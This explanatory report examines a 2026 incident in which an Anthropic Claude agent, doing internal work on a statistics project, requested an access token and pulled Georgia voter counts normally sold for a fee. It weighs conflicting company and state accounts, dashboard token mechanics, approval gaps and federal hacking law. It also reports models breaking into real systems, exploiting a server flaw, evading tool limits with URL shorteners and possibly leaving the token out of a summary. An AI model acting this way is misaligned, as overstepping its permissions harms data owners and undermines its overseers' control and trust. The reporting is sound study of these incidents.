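# How Anthropic's Claude agent obtained Georgia vote-count data without authorization, and what Anthropic disclosed about it

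## What happened, and where does the information come from?

In 2026 an AI model from the Claude family, made by the American company Anthropic, obtained election figures from the state of Georgia that nobody had asked it to get. Someone at Anthropic was using the model on a statistics project that called for public data. The model requested a token, a kind of digital pass, for a web page of figures and pulled totals for groups of voters. Anthropic says this information normally requires a fee. The company and the state agree that Claude did not enter Georgia's voter registration system, alter any voting record or retrieve any individual voter's record. They disagree about whether a payment barrier stood in the way. Georgia's secretary of state, whose office oversees the state's elections, denies that one did.

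The public learned of the incident in two steps. On October 9, Anthropic published a report on things Claude had done that its users had not intended, but did not name the organizations affected. On October 25 and 26, just over a week before the midterm elections, the secretary of state's office and Anthropic's spokespeople confirmed to reporters that Claude had taken data from Georgia. The amount of data was modest. The incident drew attention because of how Claude obtained the data, and because Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI had already disclosed a series of cases in which their models acted without authorization.

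### Basic concepts

Claude was working as an agent, meaning an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or code, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent chooses an action, takes in the result and chooses the next action, sometimes hundreds of times. The person who set the goal need not approve any of these steps, so a model asked for public data can end up requesting access to something that person never mentioned.

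The step at issue was Claude's request for an access token, a string of characters that a website issues to a visitor or program and then accepts as permission to request data. A bank's site issues a token only after the customer logs in, while many public pages silently issue one to every browser that opens them. The request alone therefore doesn't show whether Claude got past anything meant to keep it out. This token was for a dashboard, a web page that shows figures by querying a database. The charts on such a page often display only part of what the database can return, and a program with a valid token may be able to send its own queries.

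Claude retrieved aggregate counts, which are totals for groups of voters and contain no records of individuals. Turnout in a county would be one example, but Anthropic's spokespeople have not specified which totals Claude took.

All of this happened in internal use, which is Anthropic's term for its own staff using Claude in their work. Anthropic also runs evaluations, but their purpose is to measure what a model can do or how it behaves, not to get work done. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be.

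The distinction matters because Anthropic's more serious incidents of 2026 came out of evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models. How much the models should have worked out for themselves is debatable. It is less debatable in the Georgia case, because a project to pull public data needs the real internet, and nothing in Anthropic's statements suggests that anyone told Claude the websites were fake.

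### The sources and what each can show

Nearly everything known about the case comes from Anthropic and the Georgia secretary of state's office, and both have a stake in how the public sees it. The Trump administration had already criticized Anthropic for disclosing incidents inadequately, and the state was days away from an election and wanted people to trust the count.

The source closest to the events is Anthropic's October 9 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic can consult the transcripts, which are the stored records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool actions. The company sorted the behavior it had found into four categories. The one relevant to Georgia is Claude working around a restriction to reach data "gated by a token or a fee". The other three are Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on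 a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and using URL shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it acknowledged giving less detail about each case for the same reasons. It said only that some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States, and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic also judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. That judgment may well be right, but outsiders had little means of checking it without the organizations' names.

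Georgia's name became public on Sunday, October 25. Reuters credited the news site Axios with the first report, but WSB-TV, a local television station, had reported part of the story about two hours earlier. In its article, *AI bot accessed public voter data through Georgia data hub, state says* (2026), Deputy Secretary of State Jordan Fuchs confirmed that a bot associated with Anthropic had accessed "publicly available data" through the Data Hub, the Secretary of State's public website for election data. Fuchs said the bot had not entered the voter registration system, which is separate from the hub. The office did not specify what data the bot had taken.

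The Axios story followed at 6:26 p.m. Eastern time. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) includes a short statement from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company was using the model internally to gather public data for a statistics project. The spokesperson said nobody told the model to seek anything else, but it "requested a token to query a dashboard" whose information is normally available only for a fee. Anthropic had since added measures to block such actions, according to the spokesperson.

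The rest of the article calls for more caution. The headline's claim that Claude bypassed a paywall is the reporters' wording. They attributed it to both Georgia officials and Anthropic, but the Anthropic statement they quoted mentions a token and a fee, not a paywall, and the state rejected the claim the next day. The article's account of friction between the White House and Georgia over when to go public comes from one unnamed source.

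The first version of the Axios article contained an error that spread to other outlets. In that version, last updated at 6:28 p.m., Curi and Isenstadt wrote in their own words that Claude had accessed the counts "in a training run". This contradicted the spokesperson's statement two paragraphs later, which described internal use on a statistics project. By 6:50 the reporters had changed their sentence to match the statement. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count information behind paywall, Axios reports* (2026) quoted the reporters' original sentence but attributed it to an Anthropic spokesperson, who, judging by the Axios article, never said it. Reuters' updated story, *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026), drops the phrase and draws on a statement from Anthropic instead. The next day, AiSeek's news summary *Claude accessed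 Georgia’s paid election data during training* (2026) still repeated the error in its headline, labelled it a fact and credited it to Anthropic.

The distinction matters because during training a developer is still changing the model, often using artificial tasks, and bad behavior at that stage may be gone by the time anyone relies on the model. Anthropic described a model that one of its own people was using for work. That is much closer to how a paying customer would use it, so the episode is better evidence of what a customer might encounter.

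On Monday, October 26, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the main newspaper in Georgia's capital, published a fuller account, *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* (Wickert and Groves, 2026). The reporters quoted a second statement from Anthropic, in which a spokesperson said that the model "pulled only aggregate counts" and that anyone could derive these counts from voter data the state provides for a fee. They also quoted Robert Sinners, a spokesperson for the secretary of state, who said there had been no breach, no hack and "zero reason to make any changes" to the office's public website. They noted that officials had not said when the access took place.

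The same day, Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger described the data as publicly available and said the office had done its "due diligence", according to WSB-TV's *Georgia Secretary of State says AI bot had no access to sensitive* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reports that a formal statement from the office said Anthropic had confirmed that its agent did not bypass a paywall. This is the state's version of what Anthropic told it, and none of the Anthropic statements that these outlets quote includes such a confirmation.

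Georgia's officials are well placed to describe how their own website works and which systems connect to which, but they can say much less about what the Anthropic employee asked for or what was in the model's reasoning when it requested the token. The public depends on Anthropic for that information. The one outside expert in this coverage is Andy Green, who teaches cybersecurity at Kennesaw State University in Georgia. He looked into the Data Hub and the website and told WSB-TV that sensitive information did not appear to be accessible there. His finding supports the state's account of private data, but inspecting the website cannot establish what Claude did on it.

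### Was Georgia the unnamed agency in the October 9 report?

Anthropic's spokespeople gave reporters a few sentences about Georgia. The October 9 report is more detailed and includes a case that closely resembles Georgia's. Much of the later coverage used details from that case to fill out the spokespeople's account, which is legitimate only if the two cases are the same.

Wickert and Groves wrote in the Journal-Constitution that Anthropic officials "appeared to reference the Georgia incident" in the report. They cited its account of a researcher who had used Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, on a statistics project that required public data from the website of an agency Anthropic did not identify. Reuters was more cautious, placing the passage about tokens and fees beside the Georgia news without saying the two were connected.

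Most of the evidence supports the connection. Both accounts describe a person inside Anthropic using Claude on a statistics project to pull public data from a government website. The Georgia statement mentions a token and a fee, the same two barriers Anthropic used to define one of its four categories. The timing also fits. Raffensperger's office told WSB-TV that Anthropic first contacted it on October 8, and a day later Anthropic wrote that it had notified every agency involved. When asked about the incident, Raffensperger referred to what Anthropic had said "in their report". That is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic also investigated the Georgia case and he may have meant those findings.

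However, Anthropic has not confirmed the connection in any of the statements that these outlets quote. Its spokespeople confirmed that Claude took data from Georgia, but did not say that Georgia was the agency in the report. The closest thing to confirmation is a secondhand account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026). It summarizes an October 26 Guardian story that cites Anthropic as saying, about the Georgia case, that Claude had found a loophole in an old version of the agency's website, which issued access tokens to visitors. If a spokesperson told the Guardian this about Georgia, that would nearly settle the question. But the Guardian's reporters may equally have taken the passage from the October 9 report and applied it to Georgia themselves, and the summary doesn't show which happened.

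It is also possible in principle that Claude did something similar at another state's agency. Anthropic wrote of several cases involving government websites and did not say how many fell into each category. The connection is an inference, but it is very probably right, because two separate statistics projects, each with a token, a fee and a government website, would be quite a coincidence.

Some of the most often repeated facts about the Georgia case depend on that inference. One is that the model was Mythos 5. That name comes from the October 9 report, while the spokespeople's quoted statements refer only to Claude or "the model". Another is that the access happened in June or later, which follows only if the model was Mythos 5. Even then, the access could have happened earlier, since a company's staff can use a model before its public release.

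## How did Claude get the vote counts?

According to Anthropic's spokespeople, Claude requested an access token from a government website, used it to query the database behind a dashboard, and received totals for groups of voters. Further details come from the October 9 report, assuming that Georgia was the agency it left unnamed. The detail about an old version of the agency's website comes third-hand from Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026).

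The table gives the steps in their likely order.

| Step | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| A researcher at Anthropic gives Claude Mythos 5 a statistics project that needs public data from an agency's website | Anthropic's account of the unnamed agency, reported by Wickert and Groves. For Georgia, Anthropic has confirmed the project but not the model |
| Claude comes across information that normally costs a fee | Anthropic, on Georgia, said the dashboard contained such information. Whether Claude saw any mention of a fee is unknown |
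| Claude requests a token, which nobody asked it to do | Anthropic, on Georgia |
| An old version of the website issues the token | The Guardian, citing Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny |
| Claude queries the dashboard and receives aggregate counts | Anthropic, on Georgia |
| The session ends and the researcher does something with the counts | Unknown |

The most important fact, whether Claude saw the fee before it requested the token, is uncertain. The spokesperson told Curi and Isenstadt that the dashboard "contained information normally available for a fee", which is consistent with either order. Claude may have found a page selling the data and then looked for a way to get it without paying. Or it may have looked for figures, found a dashboard, and requested a token much as a browser would, without ever seeing a price.

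The wording of the October 9 report favors the account in which Claude saw the price. Anthropic wrote of Claude "working around a restriction", which is hard to do without running into the restriction first. But the restriction in that category could be either a token or a fee, so Claude may have run into only a demand for a token. The Guardian used the word "loophole", according to Bot Mutiny's summary, which also suggests that Claude went looking for a way in. Still, people who already knew about the fee chose these words afterwards. The transcript would show what Claude saw at the time.

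### How a dashboard gives out tokens

A public dashboard usually loads in two stages. The browser first downloads a page containing a layout, empty charts and code, while the figures remain in a database on a server. The code then requests a token from the server and attaches it to every query. The server checks the token, runs the query and returns numbers, which the code draws as bars or lines. The visitor doesn't see these steps, which take about a second.

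On a public page, the server uses the token mostly to count each visitor's queries, cut off programs that send too many, and refuse requests from expired sessions. Many organizations rent their dashboard software from an outside company, whose server can also use the token to identify which customer's data a query concerns.

A token that restricts access, like the one a bank issues after login, looks the same as one that doesn't. In the most common design, whoever holds a token can use it. That includes a program, which can often get the same token as a browser by sending the same request.

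A problem can arise when the database holds more than the page displays. In an invented example, a city publishes a dashboard of dog licenses with one chart, which shows the number of licenses in each district. The database also records the breed of each dog and the year of each license, and the city sells a table that breaks the totals down by district, breed and year. The code behind the chart only requests licenses by district. But if the server checks only whether the token is valid, anyone with a token can request licenses by district, breed and year, and get the table that the city sells.

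In that example, the page has no button for the paid table, but the server doesn't block queries for it. The city could fix this by having the server check each query against a list of what the token permits, or by giving the dashboard a separate database that holds only the free figures. Developers can easily miss this kind of mistake because they tend to test a dashboard by clicking through it, which only produces the queries they built, while an agent that writes its own code can send others.

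Neither Anthropic nor the state has said whether Georgia's dashboard had this weakness. Anthropic's statements establish only that a token was enough for Claude to get the counts.

If the detail about the old version is right, it could explain how such a weakness lasted. Organizations often leave an old website running after they replace it, sometimes to keep old links working and sometimes because nobody remembers to switch it off. The old site can keep issuing tokens under rules the new site has dropped, and those tokens may still work on a live database. An expert who inspects the current website, as Andy Green did for WSB-TV, could easily find nothing wrong with it.

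However, the detail fits poorly with the state's response. Robert Sinners, the secretary of state's spokesperson, saw no reason to change the public website. An office that had just learned that an old site was giving access to data it sells would normally want to shut that site down. The office may have already done so, or it may not regard these counts as something it sells. The detail may also belong to a different agency. Bot Mutiny notes that the public record does not show whether Georgia has changed how the dashboard issues tokens.

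### How this differs from breaking in

By the published accounts, Claude requested a token from the website, and the website issued one. Nothing that Anthropic or Georgia has said suggests that Claude posed as anyone or used another person's credential. Logging in with a stolen password is different, because the thief poses as someone else to get around the owner's decision about who may enter.

An attacker who exploits a software flaw sends input that makes a program do something its developers never intended. In bad cases, the server runs the attacker's commands, and the attacker may then be able to read files, change them or move on to other machines. Anthropic reported that Claude ran commands on a server through a basic flaw, but put that in a separate category from data behind a token or a fee. A dashboard token normally gives far less power, because its holder can only query the database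 for figures.

"Hack" is a poor word for what Anthropic has described, but Claude could still have done something wrong even though the website returned the data. Servers often release data by mistake, and security specialists consider this a flaw, called broken access control, even when the code runs as written. Someone who notices the mistake and uses it to get paid data for free is going beyond ordinary browsing.

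How serious Claude's action was depends on what the token was for and what Claude could see of the owner's wishes. If the site gives every visitor the same token and doesn't mention a fee, Claude used code to do roughly what anyone does by opening the page. If the site offered the data for sale and Claude then found an old page that let it avoid paying, it worked around a restriction it had good reason to respect. Anthropic's own classification suggests something closer to the second possibility, though whether the fee amounted to a paywall is disputed.

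Anthropic's other case of gated data involved a local government's property map. Such maps commonly let anyone look up a piece of land for free and see who owns it or what it is worth. Some local governments also sell the complete set of records, so the restriction applies to the collection as a whole. A program that looks up properties one at a time could assemble the set that the government sells, although no single query would look improper.

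According to Anthropic, Georgia sells the underlying voter data. Claude took only totals, which is less data than buyers receive.

On both kinds of site, the instruction to collect public data doesn't settle what an agent is allowed to take. The property records are public, and Georgia's vote counts are too, in a sense, but public data is not always free, and its owner may offer it through one channel and not another. The property-map case also makes it harder to blame the Georgia episode entirely on one badly configured dashboard.

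### Did a human approve it?

Curi and Isenstadt wrote that Claude accessed the data "without human authorization", and Reuters used the same phrase in its account of Anthropic's statement. The spokesperson is quoted making the narrower claim that Claude requested the token "without being asked to". This means the token was Claude's idea, but it doesn't show whether anyone had a chance to stop it.

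The researcher broadly authorized the session by giving Claude the project and access to the internet. It is unclear whether the researcher also had to approve individual actions. Software for running agents can pause before an action, show the user what the model is about to do, and wait for approval. These pauses become tiresome in a job with hundreds of steps, so users often turn them off or approve a whole class of actions in advance.

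Approval in advance could easily have covered the token request. If the researcher had allowed Claude to send requests to the agency's website, software that checks only the address would have let Claude ask for a token as well as load a page. Even a researcher who was approving each action separately might have approved the token request, because to most people it would look like one more line of technical text.

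Anthropic has not said which of these arrangements was in place. Most likely, nobody specifically approved the token request. If the researcher had reviewed and approved it, the phrase "without being asked to" would be literally true but quite misleading, and Anthropic would have had an obvious reason to mention the approval. Even then, the researcher could only have approved the action on Anthropic's behalf, which would not establish whether the state permitted it.

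Anthropic does have at least one system that brings in a person while a model is working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspect ones as they happen. When it flags an action, it blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But Anthropic built this classifier to catch models that aggressively probe or escape a testing environment, or that unexpectedly get onto the internet. Claude was not in a test, and it was supposed to be on the internet for the statistics project. Its request for a token would not obviously have been flagged, even if the classifier had been monitoring it.

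It is also unclear whether Claude told the researcher what it had done. Anthropic could answer this from the transcript, but its quoted statements do not address it. Agents usually finish a job with a summary of their work, and a mention of the token there would have given the researcher a chance to notice the problem immediately. Without one, the table of vote counts would have looked like any other public data. Claude may have left the token out without intending to conceal it, since a model that treats a token request as routine has no more reason to report it than to list every page it opened.

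### What Anthropic has not published

Neither Anthropic nor Georgia has given the date of the access. Anthropic also has not published the researcher's written instructions to Claude. The spokesperson described the project as an effort "to pull public data," but the original wording could change how readers judge the episode. A request for turnout by county from the state's free pages would have given Claude much less discretion than a request for the most detailed figures it could find.

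The transcript, including Claude's reasoning when it requested the token, is also unpublished. Bot Mutiny adds that the public record does not show how long the access lasted or how many queries Claude made. Those numbers would help distinguish one quick lookup from systematic collection. Anthropic's assurance that Claude took only aggregate counts does not indicate how many it took, because a database can produce a handful of totals or many thousands, depending on how finely a query divides the voters.

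Anthropic has also not said what happened to the counts, which is arguably the most practical open question for the state. The researcher may have used them in the project or thrown them away, and Anthropic may have deleted its copies or offered to pay the fee.

Anthropic gave protecting the organizations' systems as a reason for saying little. That is a good reason to keep the technical steps private, especially if an old website is still issuing tokens. It is a weaker reason to withhold the date, the general wording of the researcher's request or what happened to the data, because none of these would help anyone repeat what Claude did.

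## What data did Claude get, and was it behind a paywall?

Neither Anthropic nor Georgia has identified any of the counts that Claude retrieved. Georgia publishes some voter totals for free and sells lists from which a buyer can calculate many more, so whether Claude took data that normally costs money depends on which totals it requested.

The answer also depends on what people mean by a paywall. The word usually means a barrier on a website that withholds information until the visitor pays, but information can be sold without one. For example, if a town sells maps at a counter and accidentally leaves the same maps on an open web page, someone who downloads them avoids the fee without bypassing a barrier.

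### What each side said

Anthropic's two statements about the fee differ slightly. Anthropic told Axios that the fee was for information in the dashboard. It told Wickert and Groves that the fee was for a separate product, the voter data from which people can derive the counts. The second statement could be true even if Georgia provided the counts themselves for free.

Georgia's officials mentioned only public data. Sinners, the secretary of state's spokesperson, told Wickert and Groves that Claude had accessed voter information "just as anyone else in this country can". He also denied any "unlawful or harmful tampering" with that information or with election systems. Tech Times UK quotes Raffensperger as saying that "accessing public information is not a hack" and that pretending otherwise is "reckless and dangerous".

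Raffensperger's office also said Anthropic had confirmed that its agent bypassed no paywall. None of these outlets quotes Anthropic repeating or correcting that claim. The lack of a correction slightly supports the state's account, since a company would normally object if a government falsely said it had confirmed something. But Anthropic had just told the office that its model had taken data from the office's website, and it may not have wanted to argue publicly over one word.

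Tech Times UK describes the Data Hub as free, but none of the officials it quotes uses that word. They say "public" or "publicly available", and in Georgia, data described that way can still cost money. State election law, as given in Justia's *2018 Georgia Code* (2018), opens most data on registered voters to public inspection, but the state charges for copies. Carroll County's *Voter List Order Form* says that voter lists are "available to the public" and that the secretary of state sets the price. So the state's description of the data doesn't contradict Anthropic's mention of a fee, and the two accounts directly conflict only over the word "paywall".

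The word "paywall" came from Curi and Isenstadt at Axios, who attributed the claim to both sides. If a Georgia official did describe a paywall to them, the office reversed itself within a day. It seems more likely that they attributed the claim loosely. By then WSB-TV had quoted Fuchs, the deputy secretary of state, calling the data public. Curi and Isenstadt may have meant only that both sides confirmed the access.

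### What Georgia gives away and what it sells

The Georgia Secretary of State's *Election Data Hub* includes an interactive voter turnout page, which is a dashboard in the sense used here, but neither side has said it was the one Claude queried. The site's menu also links to election results, registration statistics, absentee voter files and files on who voted in past elections. The only item in that group labelled as something to order is "Order Voter Lists".

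The free figures are fairly detailed. In the spring of 2026 the office added a filter to its turnout map that separates voters by the party ballot they chose, according to Georgia CEO's *New Georgia Election Tool Breaks Down Voter Turnout by Party* (2026). Nearly 80,000 people had voted early in the primary by then. Of these, roughly 44,000 (54.9%) took a Democratic ballot, 35,000 (43.5%) a Republican one and 1,300 (1.6%) a non-partisan one. These are aggregate counts of the kind Anthropic described.

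Journalists use the hub routinely. The Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Georgia flags over 200,000 voters for inactive status after audit* (2025), for example, uses the hub's total of 8,390,590 registered voters, almost a million of them inactive. Inactive voters are still registered, but election officials have had no recent contact with them.

The state sells the list of voters itself. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Order Voter Registration Lists and Files* gives the price as $485 for the whole state, $70 for one county and $35 for up to five precincts, the small areas into which counties divide their voters. Each row gives one voter's name, address, birth year, race, gender, registration date and electoral districts, along with the date the person last voted and the party ballot they last chose. The list does not show whom anyone voted for, because ballots are secret.

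The office emails buyers the file after they pay. It quotes a two-week processing time and accepts no custom orders. It puts the revenue toward keeping the voter rolls accurate. A condition of the sale is that nobody may use the data for commercial purposes, as Carroll County reminds its residents.

The price list is the best evidence for the state's denial. The office sells files on individual voters, but not ready-made totals or paid access to a dashboard. Buyers receive an email two weeks after paying, and payment unlocks nothing on the website, so as far as the list shows, Claude could not have paid at the dashboard. But the list covers only what the office sells now, and an older version of the site may have worked differently.

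Anthropic says people can derive the counts Claude took from the voter list. If that is right, Claude must have retrieved counts of voters, such as the number registered in a county or the number who turned out on a given date, and not candidates' totals, because the list has no columns about candidates. Much of the coverage calls the data "vote counts", which is imprecise.

### The same count, obtained three ways

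Someone who wants, for example, the number of active voters aged 30 to 34 in Cobb County, a large suburban county northwest of Atlanta, could look for it on a free page, compute it from a purchased list or get it by querying a dashboard.

The free page is the simplest source. From 2008 to 2014, Cobb County published registration counts by age group, district and precinct, with separate tables for active and inactive voters. It now sends readers to the secretary of state's website for current figures, which are probably in the *Georgia Active Voters Report*. If the state still divides each county's voters by age, as Cobb did, the answer is in a single cell of a table.

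The Cobb list costs $70 and arrives as a CSV file, according to an order form from the Georgia Secretary of State (2022). A CSV file is a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open. The buyer then has to count the rows that are marked active and have a birth year from 1992 to 1996.

The total is slightly off because the list gives only birth years. In October 2026, the total would include some people born in late 1996, who are still 29, and miss some born in late 1991, who are still 34. These errors roughly cancel out, so the total should be close to the one on a free page.

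A program with a valid token can send a dashboard query for the number of active voters in Cobb County by age group. The server counts the voters and returns one number for each group, so it doesn't need to send any names.

| Source | Price | What the user receives | How finely the user can divide the voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free page | Nothing | Totals | Only in the ways the publisher chose |
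| Purchased list | $70 for a county, $485 for the state | One row for every voter | By any combination of columns |
| Dashboard query | Nothing, once a program has a token | Totals | As finely as the server allows |

A simple count like this one is on a free page, so nobody would need to buy a list to get it. The fee matters mainly when someone wants to combine categories that the free tables list separately.

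Suppose a county has two precincts with 1,000 voters each, and half of its 2,000 voters are under 40. One free table gives the number of voters in each precinct, and another gives the number in each age group. Both tables would be the same whether the first precinct had 50, 500 or 950 voters under 40, so they can't be used to work out the actual number. The purchased list would provide it, as would a dashboard query if the server accepted one that combined age and precinct.

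Claude seems more likely to have taken detailed counts than simple ones. Statisticians often need counts that combine categories to study how one characteristic varies with another. And if the figures had been in a free table, Claude could have downloaded it without requesting a token. Neither point is conclusive, since agents often query a database even when a finished table exists.

Aggregate data is not always anonymous, because a very detailed count can describe a single person. If a small precinct has only one 90-year-old voter, the total for that age and precinct describes only that voter. Little privacy would be at stake in this case, because Georgia already sells that voter's name, address and birth year.

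### Can both accounts be true?

The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if the dashboard was public but its database could return more detailed counts than its charts showed. Georgia would then be right that Claude used a public page with no paywall. Anthropic would also be right that people normally pay to get such counts, because they have to buy the list and do the counting themselves. Anthropic could truthfully have told the state that Claude had bypassed no paywall. Sinners's comparison with "anyone else in this country" would still be exaggerated, since few visitors to a website write their own database queries.

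The accounts are also compatible, though less easily, if Claude took only totals that Georgia publishes for free. Someone who bought a voter list could compute the same totals, so what Anthropic told Wickert and Groves would still be true. But if Georgia was the agency Anthropic left unnamed, it would be odd for Anthropic to have reported that Claude worked around a restriction. Claude may have seen the price of the voter lists and never found the free table. Anthropic's staff, reading the transcript afterwards, might then have assumed that the data had to be bought.

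The two accounts can't both be true if a web page demanded payment and Claude found a way around it. Georgia flatly denies that this happened, and nothing on its price list would be behind such a page. But it also seems unlikely that no fee was involved at all. That would mean Anthropic gave Axios a false account that made its own model look worse, and companies rarely invent a fee that their product avoided paying. Georgia's officials, by contrast, had an incentive to deny that an AI model had got around a barrier on their website, because any suggestion of this a week before an election would alarm voters.

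EconoTimes' *Claude's Georgia Data Hub Query Returned Aggregate Counts, Anthropic Says* (2026) adds some evidence that the data normally required a fee. It reports that, according to the October 9 report, the model found old online instructions for requesting a token and then queried the agency's database without paying the usual fee. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and was paraphrasing, so the wording may not be Anthropic's. If the paraphrase is accurate, Anthropic linked the fee to the data Claude took, not just to some other product.

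The evidence therefore better supports the claim that Claude avoided a fee than the claim that it bypassed a paywall. The fee was small by the state's current prices, at which data on every registered voter in Georgia, as of one date, costs $485. The ban on commercial use may matter more than the fee. Anyone ordering a list can learn of that condition, but a program that gets its totals from a dashboard may never be shown it. It is unclear whether a statistics project inside an AI company would count as commercial, and Anthropic has not said what the project was for.

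Either side could largely settle the dispute by publishing one of Claude's queries with the token removed, or a list of the categories Claude requested. Readers could then check whether the same totals were on a free page.

### What Claude did not reach

The Data Hub, which publishes statistics, is separate from the voter registration system, which holds the official record of who may vote. Counties tally ballots on other equipment that neither system controls. Both sides say Claude did not enter the registration system or take any individual's record.

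The evidence that Claude did not affect any vote is very strong, because nothing it is known to have done could have changed one. It requested totals from a statistics database, and reading a total does not alter the underlying records. Claude also could not have seen the midterm results early, because Anthropic first contacted the state about the incident on October 8, according to WSB-TV, and the election was on November 3.

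The evidence on individual records is good but less direct. WSB-TV reports that the secretary of state's office and later Anthropic investigated, and that both found the bot had no access to sensitive information such as Social Security numbers. Neither has published detailed findings. But a false statement from Anthropic would have been risky, because web servers usually log the requests they receive, and if Georgia's did, the state could have checked Anthropic's account against the log.

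Even if Claude had obtained every row of the statewide list, it would have had names, addresses and voting dates that any member of the public can buy, but not Social Security numbers, driver's license numbers or full dates of birth. The Georgia Secretary of State's office leaves those out of the lists it sells, and it declined to give them even to the US Department of Justice. In the office's *Secretary Raffensperger Continues Fight to Keep Georgians’ Social Security Numbers*, a spokesperson said state lawmakers would have to change the law before the office could release them.

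Andy Green, the Kennesaw State University professor who inspected the hub and the office's website, said he saw no sensitive information there. He also told WSB-TV viewers that nobody had compromised their voting records or altered their votes. His inspection is good evidence that votes were not altered, because anyone who examines the hub can see that it offers statistics and no way to cast or change a ballot. It is weaker evidence about voting records, since WSB-TV does not report that he saw Claude's transcript or the state's server logs.

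### How "voter data" misled readers

Many headlines used the phrase "voter data", which is accurate but covers almost everything discussed above, including turnout percentages, lists of names and addresses, and files of Social Security numbers. A reader who sees that an AI model "accessed voter data" without permission a week before an election could reasonably think it obtained Social Security numbers.

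Some editors added a qualification. Fox Business used the headline *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* (Compton, 2026), but the shorter title it supplied for browsers and search engines was "Anthropic's Claude AI accessed Georgia voter data". People who saw only the search result would have missed the most important words, "publicly available". Scripps News added in its headline for *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026) that officials saw no foul play, but not that the data consisted of totals.

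Headlines about "vote counts" created another false impression, that Claude had seen election results. Some also presented the disputed paywall claim as an admission by Anthropic. Kanchwala's headline, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, attributes to Anthropic a claim that appears in none of the company's quoted statements. The summary beneath it describes the counts as "publicly available" and, in the next sentence, says the dashboard's data is normally sold for a fee. Both may be right, but a reader would need to know how Georgia distributes its election data to see why.

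"Publicly available" can also mislead. It is accurate in that Claude did not expose anyone's secrets, but many people will take it to mean that the data was free and assume that Claude only opened a web page.

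## Was the access against the law?

Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary of Homeland Security who comments on national security for CNN, wrote on X that "if done by a human, this would be a federal crime," according to Raw Story's *Horror as rogue AI smashes through paywall to grab voter data* (2026). The article quotes no legal ground for her claim, and its headline omits the words "if done by a human". It also relies on Axios's account that Claude bypassed a paywall, which Georgia disputes. An anonymous account, Lawprofblawg, called for a criminal investigation of whoever allowed Claude to do it.

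Georgia's officials disagree, though their denial is narrower than it sounds. Sinners, the secretary of state's spokesperson, told Wickert and Groves that there had been no breach, hack or "unlawful or harmful tampering". Tampering means changing something, which nobody accuses Claude of doing. His office doesn't prosecute computer crimes, but its view matters because these laws depend heavily on what a computer's owner permits. Any defense lawyer would cite Sinners's statement that Claude had done only what anyone in the country can do.

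The October coverage reports no criminal investigation, charge or lawsuit over the incident. The only investigations WSB-TV mentions are the state office's and Anthropic's own.

### The federal law

Kayyem was probably thinking of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". A person who logs in by guessing a stranger's password acts without authorization. Exceeding authorized access means using a computer with permission but obtaining information on it that one has no right to obtain.

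The Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet. A first offense of this kind is normally a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in prison. It becomes a felony if, for example, the offender acted for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000.

The Act concerns authorization from the computer's owner. When Curi and Isenstadt wrote that Claude acted "without human authorization", they were describing what people at Anthropic had told it to do. Breaking into a server would violate the Act even if an employee ordered the agent to do it, but opening a public page would not, even if nobody had asked the agent to.

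The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which also began in Georgia. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, took money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors argued that his improper purpose made the search a crime. The Court disagreed, 6–3. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that both phrases in the Act call for a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" into whether a person can enter a computer, or a particular area within it. Van Buren could enter the database, so his reasons for searching it didn't matter.

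In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and policies count too. The answer makes little difference for a login page, which usually enforces the owner's policy. It matters a great deal if a website's owner charges for data but the server doesn't check whether a visitor has paid, which may be what happened in Georgia.

In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking a contract or a website's terms of service, with narrow exceptions. Prosecutors must also be able to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. The policy doesn't bind judges or prevent private lawsuits, but it makes a federal prosecution over an unpaid fee less likely.

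### Public pages and automated collection

The best-known ruling on public websites is *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). The data company hiQ used software to copy public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn ordered hiQ to stop and tried to block it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concluded that hiQ had probably not acted without authorization. The judges reasoned that nobody needs permission to read a page that is open to everyone.

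That ruling was preliminary, and hiQ later lost on other grounds. A trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and it accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. Courts in Georgia don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

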